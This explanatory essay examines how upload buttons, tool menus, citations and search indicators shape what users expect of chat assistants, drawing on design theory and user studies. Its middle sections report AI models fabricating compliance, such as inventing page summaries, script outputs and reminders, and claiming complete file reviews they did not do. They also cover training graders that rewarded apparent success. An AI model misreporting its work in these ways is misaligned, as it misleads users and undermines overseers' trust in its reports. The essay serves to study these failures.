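# What upload buttons and other product features imply about an AI model's abilities

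## What a product control tells users about an AI model

A woman wants help with her pension fund's annual report. She opens a chat assistant, clicks the plus sign beside the message box and picks the PDF. A thumbnail of the cover appears. She asks what the main risks to the fund are, and within seconds gets five clear paragraphs on inflation, interest rates and members living longer than expected. She concludes that the AI model has read the report.

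The thumbnail shows only that the app has taken the file, though it is reasonable, and often correct, to conclude that the model has received it too. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude combine a language model, which is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, with ordinary software that draws the buttons, stores the upload and selects which parts of it go to the model. An upload button can therefore work as its designers intended while the model gets only part of the file, or none of it. The same mismatch between product and model can occur with a microphone icon or a menu of tools. Psychologists and designers were writing about such mismatches long before chat assistants existed, mostly using doors, postboxes and pocket calculators as examples, and their vocabulary works well here.

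### Doors, postboxes and thumbnails

In *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), the psychologist James J. Gibson made up the noun *affordance* for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. An affordance depends on both the object and the actor. For example, a flat, rigid surface at an adult's knee height is a seat for the adult but not for a toddler. An affordance exists whether or not anyone notices it. In software, an affordance is something a person can actually do with the interface.

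Gibson's example of a postbox fits the upload button almost exactly. A postbox affords letter-mailing, but only to someone "in a community with a postal system". If the postal system were abolished, the box would look the same and still accept letters, but they wouldn't be delivered.

Donald Norman brought Gibson's term into design in 1988. In *Signifiers, not affordances* (2008), he proposed a separate term, *signifier*, for any perceivable cue that people can interpret, whether or not anybody put it there on purpose. For example, a late passenger who finds an empty platform infers that the train has gone. For Norman, the intention behind a cue makes no difference to the person relying on it. The thumbnail's designer may have meant it only to confirm the upload, but a user can reasonably take it as a sign that the model has read the file. In the revised *Design of Everyday Things*, Norman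 calls cues for actions that people cannot in fact take "misleading signifiers", "oftentimes accidental but sometimes purposeful".

*Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991) distinguishes whether an affordance exists from whether people can perceive information about it. A *false affordance* is one that people perceive but that doesn't exist, as when a locked door has a pull handle. A *hidden affordance* exists but has no perceptible cue.

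If the model never gets the file, the upload button still works for attaching it but is a false affordance for getting it read, which is what the user wants. Gaver's idea of nested affordances helps explain this, since people see pulling a handle as part of opening a door, and attaching a file is likewise part of getting it read. Gaver points out that pulling the handle shows whether the door opens, but asking about an attached PDF may not show whether the model received it, because the model may write an answer even if it did not.

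An upload button leads users to believe that the assistant reads any file they attach. This belief is a *mental model*, which the National Research Council's *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* (1987) defines as a user's understanding of what a system contains, how it works and why, sufficient for trying out actions mentally before choosing one. Users who think the assistant reads a report from cover to cover will expect a question about page 240 to work as well as one about page 2. Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983) adds that these models are incomplete, unstable and usually inaccurate, and that people keep modifying them until they get a workable result. People need to be able to notice failures to do this. If the assistant gives a plausible answer without having read the report, users see a workable result and keep their inaccurate mental model.

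### The claim in a button

An *implied competence claim* is the message, conveyed by a feature rather than by words, that a product can do a task well. *Artifact as Theory-Nexus* (Carroll and Kellogg, 1989) presented an earlier form of this idea, that designs embody psychological claims. Those claims were about usability, such as which layout people will find easy, whereas an upload button implies a claim about the product's own abilities.

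An upload button in a chat assistant implies at least that the model will receive the file. It also suggests that the model can use the file, since there would otherwise be little point in sending it. A paperclip icon in an email program doesn't imply that the program understands attachments, because they go to a person who can open them. How far users can also expect the model to do well at what people ordinarily ask about such files is less clear, and the wording around the button will strengthen or weaken that expectation.

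An advertisement makes its claim in words and pictures, usually before anyone uses the product, and a critic can quote and test it. An upload button has no wording to test, and it appears when the user needs it, next to their own file. The model may also generate a false statement, such as "I have read all 300 pages", which no employee wrote and which it may not repeat in the next conversation. By contrast, somebody at the company decided to show the button to every user, whether or not the law counts that as a claim. The button and the statement can reinforce each other, since a user who has just watched a thumbnail appear has little reason to doubt the statement.

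### How a file gets to the model

Language models process text in *tokens*. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The *context window* is the number of tokens a model can work with in one request. Anthropic's *Glossary* likens it to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training data, the large body of text the model learned from. A model may have learned a great deal about pension funds in training, but unless the training data included the uploaded report, the model can draw on the report's contents only if they are in the context window when it writes the answer.

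Long files may not fit in the model's context window. A common solution is *retrieval*, in which the software stores the file in a searchable index, looks up passages that match the user's question and puts only those in the window. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* reported that in June 2026, models in the business version of ChatGPT had a window of 128,000 tokens, of which uploaded documents could fill up to 110,000. If a document was longer, the software put the first 110,000 tokens in the window and relied on the index for the rest.

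If the pension report has 300 pages of 500 words each, it contains 150,000 words, or about 200,000 tokens. Roughly the first 165 pages fit in the context window, and text from the other 135 reaches the model only if a search retrieves it. OpenAI's GPT models ran one search per prompt. OpenAI told customers that this arrangement worked well for specific questions but could work poorly for summaries of very large documents. That makes sense because a search can find the early-retirement rule but may miss the main risks to a fund if they are scattered over dozens of pages that never use the word "risk".

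File type matters as well as length. Models differ in the kinds of input they can take (text, images, audio), and the software has to turn each file into something the model can use. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its models with vision receive a PDF as extracted text plus page images, but Word and PowerPoint files as text alone. A user who sends them the Word version of the pension report this way therefore sends it without its charts. Anthropic's documentation describes Claude as also receiving PDFs as both text and images. ChatGPT Enterprise processed spreadsheets with code in the programming language Python. OpenAI warned that if a user asked for a translation of a ten-row spreadsheet of text, the product would try a Python library, with less accurate results than the model could have produced directly.

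Some requests need an action, such as a web search or a weather lookup. A language model cannot carry these out by producing text, so it makes a *tool call*. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* gives the sequence:

1. The developer defines the available tools in the request to the model.
2. The model evaluates the user's prompt and determines whether it needs one.
3. If it does, the model puts out the tool's name and the data to pass to it.
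4. The application runs the matching code.
5. The application sends the result back.
6. The model writes its reply using the result.

OpenAI's *Function calling* gives an example in which the application's code looks up the temperature in Paris and returns 25 degrees, and the model then writes that the weather in Paris is 25C. If a model writes "I checked the weather" without calling the function, the statement is false, but it looks the same on the screen as a true one.

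### Acceptance, delivery and competence

The answer about the pension fund deserves trust only if the interface accepts the input (*acceptance*), the input's content reaches the model (*delivery*), and the model can do the task with it (*competence*). In *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, its help page as of late November 2026, OpenAI acknowledges the gap between accepting a file and using it, writing of recordings, "Attaching or previewing a file can succeed even when transcription is unavailable."

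The pension report can fail at any of these points and the user can still get her five clear paragraphs.

Suppose a user tries to upload a pension fund's report and asks for a summary of its risks. The upload stalls, she overlooks the notice, and the model receives only her typed question. It can still list inflation, interest rates and longevity from training alone, because nearly every pension fund faces these risks, and the list will pass for a summary of the report.

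The app may also accept the file but fail to pass the relevant part to the model. On page 240, the trustees disclose that the employer may stop paying in. That page lies beyond the 110,000 tokens and the search returns other passages, so the answer omits the risk she most needed to hear about. With a scanned report, even more could be lost. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*, every ChatGPT plan except Enterprise extracted the digital text from a file and discarded the images. A scanned report with no text layer consists only of images, so on that description almost none of it would have reached the model.

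A model can make mistakes about a document even when every page is in its context window. It may take the 2023 deficit for the current one or misread the axis of a chart, and the paragraph containing the mistake will be as fluent as the rest.

Users can't easily tell these three cases apart. Asking "Did you read the whole file?" is a poor test, because the reply is just more generated text. Asking for an exact sentence from page 240 and checking it against the PDF is better, but this can also mislead, because the new question may trigger a search that finds page 240 even if the original summary never drew on it. Companies also need to distinguish the three cases, because a more capable model won't help if the file never reached it.

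### Why a chat window answers anyway

A spreadsheet program cannot carry on without the file it was asked to open, so if it cannot open the file, it stops and shows an error message that alerts the user to the problem. Chat assistants have similar errors for files they do not accept. ChatGPT, for instance, does not take Google's .gdoc files, and OpenAI tells users to export them to another format first. Once a file has been accepted, however, a later failure need not produce an error, because the model can respond to whatever input it has, even if that is only the typed question. It may well reply that it finds no attachment, but that depends on how the company trained it and what the software passes along.

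Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, describe how language models differ from conventional software. A calculator has a fixed set of functions, while a chat assistant accepts any request and its output varies. Designers of conventional software could match each available action to something users wanted to do. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that this link is less clear with language models, and that people "lack adequate mental models" of the system, so they do not know how to set a goal the model can meet. If they are right, the few labelled controls in a chat window probably shape users' expectations more than controls in a spreadsheet program do, because users have few other clues to what the model can do.

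Users also take cues from the conversation itself. The essay *"AI" is bad UX* (2025), by a newsletter writer who signs as Sam, argues that conversation is the strongest interface cue. Once people find they can speak to a program, they expect of it what they expect of a person, including that it will try its best and notice if it fails. By that reasoning, a user who uploads a report and gets a discussion of its risks would assume the program had read it, as a colleague normally would have. Sam gives no user data to support the argument, which makes people sound more uniform than they are.

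### The opposite mistake

Some users make the opposite mistake and don't use features that a product has. This can happen because nothing visible shows that a feature exists, which Gaver calls a hidden affordance, or because users distrust it. Norman watched calculator users who were reasonably experienced with their machines but avoided features they knew about. One wrote down partial results for fear of wiping the memory.

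Hoefer (2025), in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, reports something similar from a trial of TellTime, a calendar that turns a spoken account of the day into entries. The system could generally handle long narratives told out of order, but some of the 18 participants dictated one short event at a time. One assumed from experience with Zoom's transcripts that they had to "speak like a computer". The computer science students were the most cautious, while people with less technical experience seemed more willing to experiment. This result is only suggestive because it comes from a small convenience sample, but it is in some tension with Sam's essay, which credits programmers' suspicion of interfaces for their success with language models. Suspicion helps a user whose file never arrived, but it can also keep people from making full use of a system that works.

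Products also change after people have learned how they work. Hoefer cites research on people who learned early on what Siri and Alexa did badly and did not try more with them after they had improved. ChatGPT's handling of PDFs changed within months. In June 2026, a subscriber outside the Enterprise plan who believed that ChatGPT ignored charts in PDFs was right. By late November, OpenAI was telling users that ChatGPT could analyze charts and diagrams in a PDF attached directly to a chat, though it might not pick up those in a PDF saved among a project's files. A user who still believed that ChatGPT ignored charts might needlessly type in their numbers by hand.

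## Users who asked a text-only chatbot to browse, run code and draw

A user who retypes a chart's numbers for a chatbot that could have read the chart expects too little of it. Users who expect too much are easier to identify from their conversations, because they ask for things the chatbot cannot do. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) searched for such requests in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations between anonymous users and a free chatbot. They started with a pilot on 500 conversations and greatly expanded the study in 2026.

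The chatbot ran from April 2023 to May 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. It passed users' messages to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and people could use it for free if they agreed to share their transcripts. The page's public source code shows that each request to OpenAI contained only the name of the model, the messages so far and some settings for generating text. The chatbot could only take and return text, and it could not browse the web, accept a file, run a program or remember an earlier conversation.

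The WildChat logs are unusually easy to interpret because no user had browsing. Anyone who typed "read this link" was writing as if the chatbot had a feature it lacked. If someone typed the same request to a commercial assistant, a researcher would have to find out whether that user's plan included browsing when the message was sent.

### Finding the requests

O'Brien and colleagues study programmers, so they kept only the English conversations that contained a block of code in Python, the most common programming language in the collection. That left 11,429 conversations. They looked for eight assumptions about the chatbot, such as that it could open a web page or run a program.

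Most conversations show none of the eight assumptions, so the researchers used language models to narrow the search. An open-weight model checked every conversation for all eight, with instructions to flag anything doubtful, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rechecked the flagged conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 then proposed labels under stricter rules. At least one researcher read each remaining conversation and accepted, rejected or added labels. After removing duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, the researchers had 754 hand-reviewed conversations, 450 of which showed at least one assumption.

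Three of the researchers labelled the same 30 conversations separately, and their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.72 after they discussed their disagreements and tightened a rule. That is respectable for material this ambiguous, but some of the 450 labels could have been different.

The 450 conversations are about 4% of those screened. The true share is probably higher, because the second screening model discarded about half of the candidates and no one looked at them. In the pilot, which used a looser list of eleven assumptions, at least two researchers found one of these assumptions in 50 of the 500 conversations.

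### What people assumed

Users most often assumed that the chatbot could read the web, which happened in 221 conversations. They pasted links to software documentation, datasets and code, and to pages they wanted to extract data from automatically. In 85 conversations they used the chatbot as a calculator, and in 84 they asked it to run code or report a program's exact output. In another 62 they wanted something other than text, such as a logo, a circuit diagram or, in one case, some calm songs. The other four assumptions appeared in five to eight conversations each, and included expecting the chatbot to remember an earlier conversation or copy code to the user's clipboard.

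Calculation differs from the other requests because a language model can often get a sum right by predicting text, whereas this one had no access to linked pages. O'Brien and colleagues labelled the calculation conversations whether or not the answer was correct, because their concern was that users treated the chatbot as a calculator, which it was not.

A request also doesn't prove that the user believed the chatbot could fulfil it. Some users were probably testing the chatbot. Others may have pasted in a whole homework assignment without considering which parts it could do, and about 27% of the conversations asking for non-text output looked like possible coursework. The researchers tried to limit this problem by leaving out user assumptions they couldn't identify reliably. For instance, they considered whether people who asked if their code "works" thought the chatbot would run it, but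 decided the phrase was too vague to tell.

Some users showed more clearly what they believed the chatbot could do. One asked five times for graphs of stock prices, and the chatbot indicated that it could not create images. On the fifth attempt, the user added, "You can make screenshots from Python results". This user seems to have believed, even after a refusal, that the chatbot could run code.

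### Where the assumptions came from

WildChat had no upload button or browsing control, so neither can have misled these users. People can evidently overestimate a chatbot even when it has no such controls, which fits Subramonyam and colleagues' argument that an open text box gives people little idea of what a language model can do.

The users may still have picked up their expectations from controls in other products. In July 2023, partway through WildChat's run, OpenAI began offering paying ChatGPT subscribers a tool that let GPT-4 run Python. Someone who had used it might well have expected the same of another chatbot built on GPT-4. The logs do not record what else people had used, and WildChat had no second version with an upload button for comparison, so we cannot use them to estimate how much a misleading button would have raised users' expectations.

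In one exchange, the chatbot's own reply implied that it could accept files, as a misleading upload button would. A user asked it to compare two data files and gave Google Drive links to them. The chatbot couldn't open the links and asked the user to provide the files "as attachments". When the user asked how to attach them, the chatbot replied that it was "unable to directly receive or process file uploads".

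The first reply created a false affordance in words by inviting the user to do something the page did not support. The requests to OpenAI did not describe the page, so the model had no information about which buttons the user could see. Without this information, a model can invite the user to attach files as easily as it can refuse to accept them.

### Five kinds of reply

O'Brien and colleagues sorted the chatbot's replies to these requests into five kinds, more than one of which could occur in the same conversation.

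**Refusing.** One user asked whether the chatbot had called a function to make the code run, and it answered, "I cannot run the code myself". This is the clearest reply a user can get, if the reason is correct. In another conversation, the chatbot refused to write a program to extract data from a website, saying this was "unethical and against the policies of OpenAI". That user would not have learned from the reply that the chatbot had no web connection.

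When users wanted a program to extract data from a particular page, the chatbot often invented names for the parts of the page and added a caveat, such as that the attributes "will depend on the website's HTML structure". This is true, but a user needs to know a fair amount about web pages to realise that the chatbot had never seen this one.

The chatbot sometimes did a different task from the one requested. A user who asked for a picture of a bell curve got Python code for drawing one and objected: "no, I mean, directly draw a plot in this chat window". Another asked for 56 to the power of 79, times 9,206, and also got a script. People who can run Python may be happy with a script, but they don't learn from it what the chatbot couldn't do.

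**Fabricated compliance** is a reply that says or implies that the system did a task it could not do. One user linked to a documentation page, and the chatbot gave "key points from the linked website" that described a different method from the one on the page. Another asked for a reminder to phone someone in two days, and the chatbot said it had set one for 2pm. Models that accept pictures can also fabricate compliance by describing an image they never received.

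A third user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The chatbot wrote a script, followed by what it presented as the script's output, two sets of four numbers. Both sets add up to 389, so checking the addition would not have revealed that one contains a 6 and the other a 14, neither of which was on the user's list.

**Attempting the task without mentioning a limitation.** A user asked the chatbot for the Earth's effective temperature, in what looked like a homework question. The chatbot worked through the calculation and got 0.6002 kelvin, barely above absolute zero. The usual answer is about 255 kelvin. The user went on to the next problem. O'Brien and colleagues do not count this as fabrication because the chatbot had not claimed to run anything. Such answers are often correct for simple sums, and each correct one gives the user another reason to think the chatbot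 has a calculator.

Guesses about linked pages could also be right. One user wanted a program to analyze a well-known dataset about the passengers of the *Titanic*, and the chatbot used the correct column names, presumably because the dataset was common in its training data. Another user linked to a more obscure weather dataset. The chatbot wrote code for month, day and hour columns that did not exist, and the program crashed. When the user reported the error, the chatbot pointed them to the wrong cause by advising them to check that the dataset had loaded correctly and contained those columns.

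Some users did realize that the chatbot was making up results. In a chess-like game, one user asked it to call a random function to choose a rook's moves, and it reported, "The random function returned the number 3". The user, who already knew enough about programming to be suspicious, questioned it over several turns about whether such a function existed, until it conceded that its numbers were "purely hypothetical examples".

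### Refusals and repeated requests

The researchers counted only refusals, by searching the chatbot's messages for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access to". They found at least one in 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%). That is probably an undercount, because the search missed less direct admissions that the chatbot couldn't do something. The refusal rate and the chance that the same user asked again in another conversation both varied widely with the type of request.

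| What the user asked for | Conversations with an explicit refusal | Internet addresses that asked in more than one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the web | 25.3% | 26 of 144 (18%) |
| Calculation | 25.9% | 7 of 77 (9%) |
| Running code | 35.7% | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Images and other non-text output | 62.9% | 0 of 62 |

One likely reason for the high refusal rate on images is that a text-only chatbot can hardly fake one. It occasionally tried, and in one case it supplied a link to a supposed screenshot, but the link led to no image. An invented summary of a web page, however, looks just like a real one because both are text.

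The researchers' choice of cases may also have widened the gap. For every row of the table except web reading, they left out conversations in which the user seemed content to receive code instead. That removes cases in which the chatbot supplied a program, which raises the share of refusals among the rest. This selection can't be the whole explanation, because the same rule applied to calculation, where refusals were about as rare as for web reading.

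The last column uses scrambled internet addresses as a rough substitute for people, since WildChat had no user accounts. One person may have several addresses, and several people may share one. Nearly half of the conversations in which users asked the chatbot to read the web came from the 26 addresses with repeat requests, about four conversations each. None of the 62 addresses with an image request had another, though about six would have if image requests had been repeated as often as requests to run code.

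O'Brien and colleagues offer two interpretations of this. The first is that users learn about the chatbot from failures they can see, such as asking for a picture and not getting one. A user who pastes a link and gets a fluent but fabricated summary has no reason to stop pasting links. This fits Norman's account of mental models, since the summary looks like a workable result.

On the second reading, disappointed users leave. Someone who wanted a picture and didn't get one may give up on the chatbot and disappear from the logs, while someone who got a fabricated summary comes back to ask for another. The repeated requests would then show only which users stayed, not what those who left had learned.

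The researchers say they cannot settle the matter with their data. Addresses that asked for images had the fewest conversations overall, which could mean that disappointed users left or that these addresses belonged to casual visitors. But the differences between the types of request persisted when the researchers adjusted for how many conversations each address had, which suggests that departures are not the full explanation. Some people may have kept using the chatbot for code and gone elsewhere for pictures, but they too had learned that this chatbot couldn't draw.

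The zero may also be misleading because the study included only conversations that contained Python code. If someone asked for a picture of a horse, got a refusal with no code and tried again the next day, neither conversation would appear. The study may have missed some repeated requests for images, and the chatbot may have refused such requests more than 62.9% of the time. Removing near-duplicates had the opposite effect, since almost all the repeats removed were requests to read the web.

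The results are what one would expect if a chatbot sustains users' false beliefs about its abilities by pretending to do what they ask, but do not prove that it does.

### False reports from newer models

GPT-3.5 and the early versions of GPT-4 are now very old, and several of the eight assumptions would be correct about today's leading assistants, which can browse, run code and make images. But newer models have still produced reports of work they had not done.

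In April 2025, the research organization Transluce published a report on a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model that worked through problems at length before answering. In a passage quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, Transluce wrote that o3 frequently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users and "elaborately justifies the fabrications when confronted by the user". Asking such a model whether it ran the code is therefore a poor check. This is one reason O'Brien and colleagues want products to describe their abilities somewhere other than in the conversation.

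OpenAI later traced o3's false claims to its training, according to Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues' *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). The graders used in training had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Public tests can also fail to penalize false claims. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks for tool use score how well a model plans, calls its tools and answers, but not whether it truthfully reports what the tools returned. When a tool fails and the model can't give the right answer, these benchmarks score an invented result the same as an honest report of the failure.

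Smyth and colleagues measured false reports directly in September 2026. They tested twelve models as agents, which worked through each task in steps, using tools to open and search files. The five tasks were reviews of large collections, such as a security audit of 100 code files. All the files fit in the models' context windows, and the tools worked. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file had reached the model.

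By this generous standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent falsely claimed a complete review, in 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file.

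Unlike WildChat's chatbot, which could not open links, these agents could have read the files, so their false claims are not fabricated compliance in the strict sense. A user who receives the report is still in much the same position. The rates also come from only five tasks, which Smyth and colleagues made demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior, so they are a poor guide to how often an assistant misreports reading a single short PDF.

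OpenAI's own figures for ordinary chats are more encouraging. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company took past ChatGPT conversations, generated a new final reply with GPT-5.6 Sol and had software label the results. The new model misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, but the test left out conversations with images or other media. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, the three GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs, despite OpenAI's earlier change to training. A model can improve on its predecessor in everyday chats and still do badly on long reviews.

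Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. This is weak evidence about false reports in particular, because the category also includes misbehavior like deleting data without permission, and OpenAI had described exaggerated claims of success as mostly low in severity.

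The software around a model can also cause false reports. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models on simulated tools, such as weather and calendar tools. Depending on the model, between 0% and 42.5% of cases included reported results from a tool that had never run. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, the test software accepted the answer and never ran the tool. In 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs where no tool ran, the model had written both. One open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B, made tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

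## How menus, citations and visual style affect what users expect

The WildChat logs can't show how much a button adds to people's expectations. To measure that, researchers have to give different people different interfaces to the same system. Several have done this, but they mostly varied the look of the page, the description of the chatbot or the citations under its answers. Researchers have studied upload buttons and tool menus much less.

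### Changing the look of the page

In 2024, two human-factors researchers asked 45 people what they expected of an unnamed chatbot. Each participant saw 26 screenshots, each showing a different typed prompt and no reply, and rated on a seven-point scale how likely the chatbot was to get the task right. The prompts covered eleven abilities, such as mathematics, web access, opening files on the user's computer and remembering earlier conversations.

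One group saw a plain white page much like ChatGPT's. Another saw white text on a black background, modelled on the Windows terminal, with start-up messages that contained no useful information. The third saw lined paper, a leather-textured sidebar, sticky notes and a handwriting font. The researchers thought the terminal would lower expectations for tasks people are good at, and the notebook would lower them for tasks computers are good at.

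For most of the prompts, the design made no significant difference. In one of the few exceptions, people who saw the terminal expected better common-sense reasoning than people who saw the notebook, which was the opposite of the prediction. With 26 prompts and three designs, a few differences like that will turn up by chance. Participants in all three groups seem to have already had their own ideas about chatbots. They were most confident that the chatbot could answer factual questions, such as the capital of Portugal, and least confident that it could read local files or remember past conversations.

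This counts against a strong version of the thesis that interfaces mislead people. If users worked out what a product can do mainly from what they see on the screen, three such different pages should have produced different expectations. The researchers suggest that experience with other chatbots may have outweighed how the pages looked.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about buttons, partly because it didn't test the effect of an upload button or a tool menu. Unlike a leather sidebar, a paperclip icon gives information about whether a chatbot can open a PDF. Participants doubted that the chatbot could read local files, so a paperclip could have changed their expectations considerably. Each design also had only 14 to 16 viewers, so a comparison of two designs would reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, which is large for this kind of study. Participants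 did not rate the terminal as significantly more technical than the notebook, or the notebook as significantly more human-like, so the designs may not have conveyed what the researchers intended. Participants also didn't type anything or read a reply.

### Changing the description or the format

A short description can change users' expectations where page design did not. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues had 140 people plan a trip with what they believed was a chatbot but was really a team of hired customer-support workers. Four groups read beforehand that the chatbot was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant", a "shrewd travel executive", an "inexperienced teenager" or a "toddler", and a fifth group read no description. The workers didn't know which description each participant had read.

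People who had read a description of the chatbot as competent expected a usability of 3.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.41 for those who had read a description of it as incompetent and 2.99 for those who had read no description. Calling the chatbot a professional therefore barely raised expectations, because people already expected a lot, while calling it a toddler lowered them considerably. An upload button may likewise do little to raise someone's general opinion of an assistant, but it could still have a large effect on a specific belief, such as whether the assistant can read files.

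After the conversation, the order reversed. People who had expected the chatbot to be like a toddler or a teenager rated its usability at 4.02, compared with 3.58 for those who had expected an expert, and they were also more willing to go on using it (4.25 against 3.42). Khadpe and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge a product by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected. But in a separate experiment, people were more eager to try a system whose description made it sound competent. So a company that wants new users has a reason to oversell its product, even if some of those users later leave disappointed.

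The travel planners could check a hotel against their list of requirements. A fluent summary of an unread report may have no visible shortcomings, so the contrast effect might not appear.

Making a system more human-like does not always make people trust it more. In *Trust by Interface*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) had 16 people ask the same GPT-4 model health questions through a chat page, an Amazon smart speaker and a home-made robot. Participants trusted the information from the chat page significantly more than the information from the robot, and the other differences were not significant. In interviews, many said they trusted text because it was familiar. The sample was tiny and came from the researchers' own institute, but as in the mock-up experiment, what people had used before seemed to matter more than how the system looked.

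The format of an answer can also change what people take the system to be. Liu, Ma and Yao (2026), in *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?*, asked 345 students on an online MBA course to imagine buying noise-cancelling headphones. Everyone saw the same products, presented either as ordinary search results, as an AI-written summary or as a conversation with a chatbot. Participants then picked words to describe the system's role, and the researchers used those choices to sort the participants into three groups. Among those who saw search results, 47.8% were in the group that saw the system mainly as a tool and 17.4% in the group that saw it as an advisor. Among those who saw the conversation, the figures were about 21% and 31.3%.

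Because Liu, Ma and Yao assigned the formats at random, their study is decent evidence that presentation affects how people classify a system. They did not ask which tasks participants thought the system could handle, so the study doesn't show that participants expected the "advisor" to be able to do more, though people probably expect better judgement from an advisor than from a tool.

### Signs that the assistant is searching

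Chat assistants increasingly show what they are doing, with lines such as "searching the web" above a reply. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a sidebar of the Edge browser. Participants looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out, explaining their thinking as they went. After a prompt, Copilot displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho".

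Participants most commonly believed that Copilot ran a web search and summarized the results. This was close to the truth, since Copilot based its answers on Bing searches. Their beliefs about the details varied much more. They widely agreed that Copilot chose information by popularity, but some took this to mean the top search results, others the pages with the most clicks, and one the answers that earlier users had liked. When Copilot failed to find something, participants often blamed their own prompts.

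Seymour and colleagues connect participants' belief that Copilot searches with the on-screen messages. That is plausible, but the interviewer began each session by asking Copilot for the day's weather, partly to show that it had access to current information, and participants may have learned from this that it could search. The study also had no comparison group without the messages. Its participants were students at one university, 17 of them women, with an average age of 25.

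Users can believe that a chatbot is searching even when it shows no "searching" message. In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), some ChatGPT users pictured it as a "super searcher" that ran a live keyword search and combined the results. At the time, ChatGPT answered most questions from its training alone. Only interviewees with technical backgrounds understood that a single trained model generated the reply. A "searching" message may therefore confirm an idea that many users already have.

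In *Building Appropriate Mental Models* (2025), Brachman and colleagues studied an assistant that could call tools to find information, with 24 participants from a large technology company. According to the blog post *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), 17 participants talked about search when describing the assistant, and only nine mentioned anything like a language model. O'Brien and colleagues, who cite the study, report that users commonly expected the assistant to choose its tools by fixed rules, as in a decision tree or database lookup. Users also expected its answers to come from the information it retrieved, not from its training.

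An assistant with search doesn't necessarily use it for every sentence. Someone who has watched it search and thinks of it as a kind of database has good reason to believe a figure that the model produced from memory. Participants in Brachman and colleagues' study were highly confident in wrong answers, and many judged a reply by simple features such as its length. Sixteen wanted to know more about how the assistant worked, but five of them never opened the details it offered.

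Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, came closer to testing such cues directly. They built four versions of a search assistant on the same GPT-4 model. The first showed only an answer, the second added links to sources, the third also showed the search query the software had written, and the fourth added a yes-or-no label showing whether the answer was in the source documents. Each of the 16 participants used all four versions.

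The additions made the gap between people's expectations and their experience more stable, but people were less satisfied with the versions that showed more information. The extra information helped them make sense of a search only if they already had a fairly complete idea of how the system worked. Some participants thought of the system's information source as both a loose mass of text and an orderly database.

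This experiment provides limited evidence about what a visible tool leads people to expect. Participants rated their expectations after hearing only that they would use "a chatbot to find information", so the ratings could not reflect the links or the query. They also rated qualities such as skill and politeness, not whether the assistant could do particular tasks.

Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing automation and control*, varied how visibly an assistant used a tool. They had 451 employed people in Germany request a business trip by chatting with an assistant. One version submitted the request as soon as it had enough information, and the other showed the details and asked for confirmation first. The difference had a significant effect on participants' ratings of trust, autonomy, transparency, ease of use and usefulness taken together, and age also had a large effect.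 But both versions could file the request, and participants gave their ratings after it had gone through, so the results might be quite different for a product that shows a tool it can't use properly.

People may learn more from a product's results than from its interface cues. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), first-time users of AI agents formed their expectations mostly from what the agents did, and less from what the interface had shown them beforehand. Many hesitated over their prompts because they didn't know what a prompt would make the agent do.

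### Citations that nobody opens

A citation is also a signifier, because a small number after a sentence suggests that the assistant opened a page and found the claim there. Researchers have run large experiments on citations, but not on most controls in a chat window.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested how links affect trust among 4,927 people chosen to be representative of American adults. Participants saw answers that Google's AI search had written to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Some saw the answers with references and links, and others saw them without. The links were valid for some participants and broken or invented for others. Links made people trust the answers more and more willing to share them, and invalid links had as much effect as valid ones. The effect of links was larger for people with less education.

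Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, got a similar result with a live question-answering system that gave zero, one or five citations. Trust rose when citations were present, even if the researchers had picked them at random, but was lower among participants who checked them. Some of those participants presumably found an irrelevant source, but participants chose whether to check, and people who already doubted an answer would have been more likely to do so.

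Seymour and colleagues' interviews suggest why so few people check the sources. The students associated citations with academic papers, where they had learned to rely on them, and seeing a link was usually enough for them. One student said of an answer that had what they needed, "I don't want to spend more time on it".

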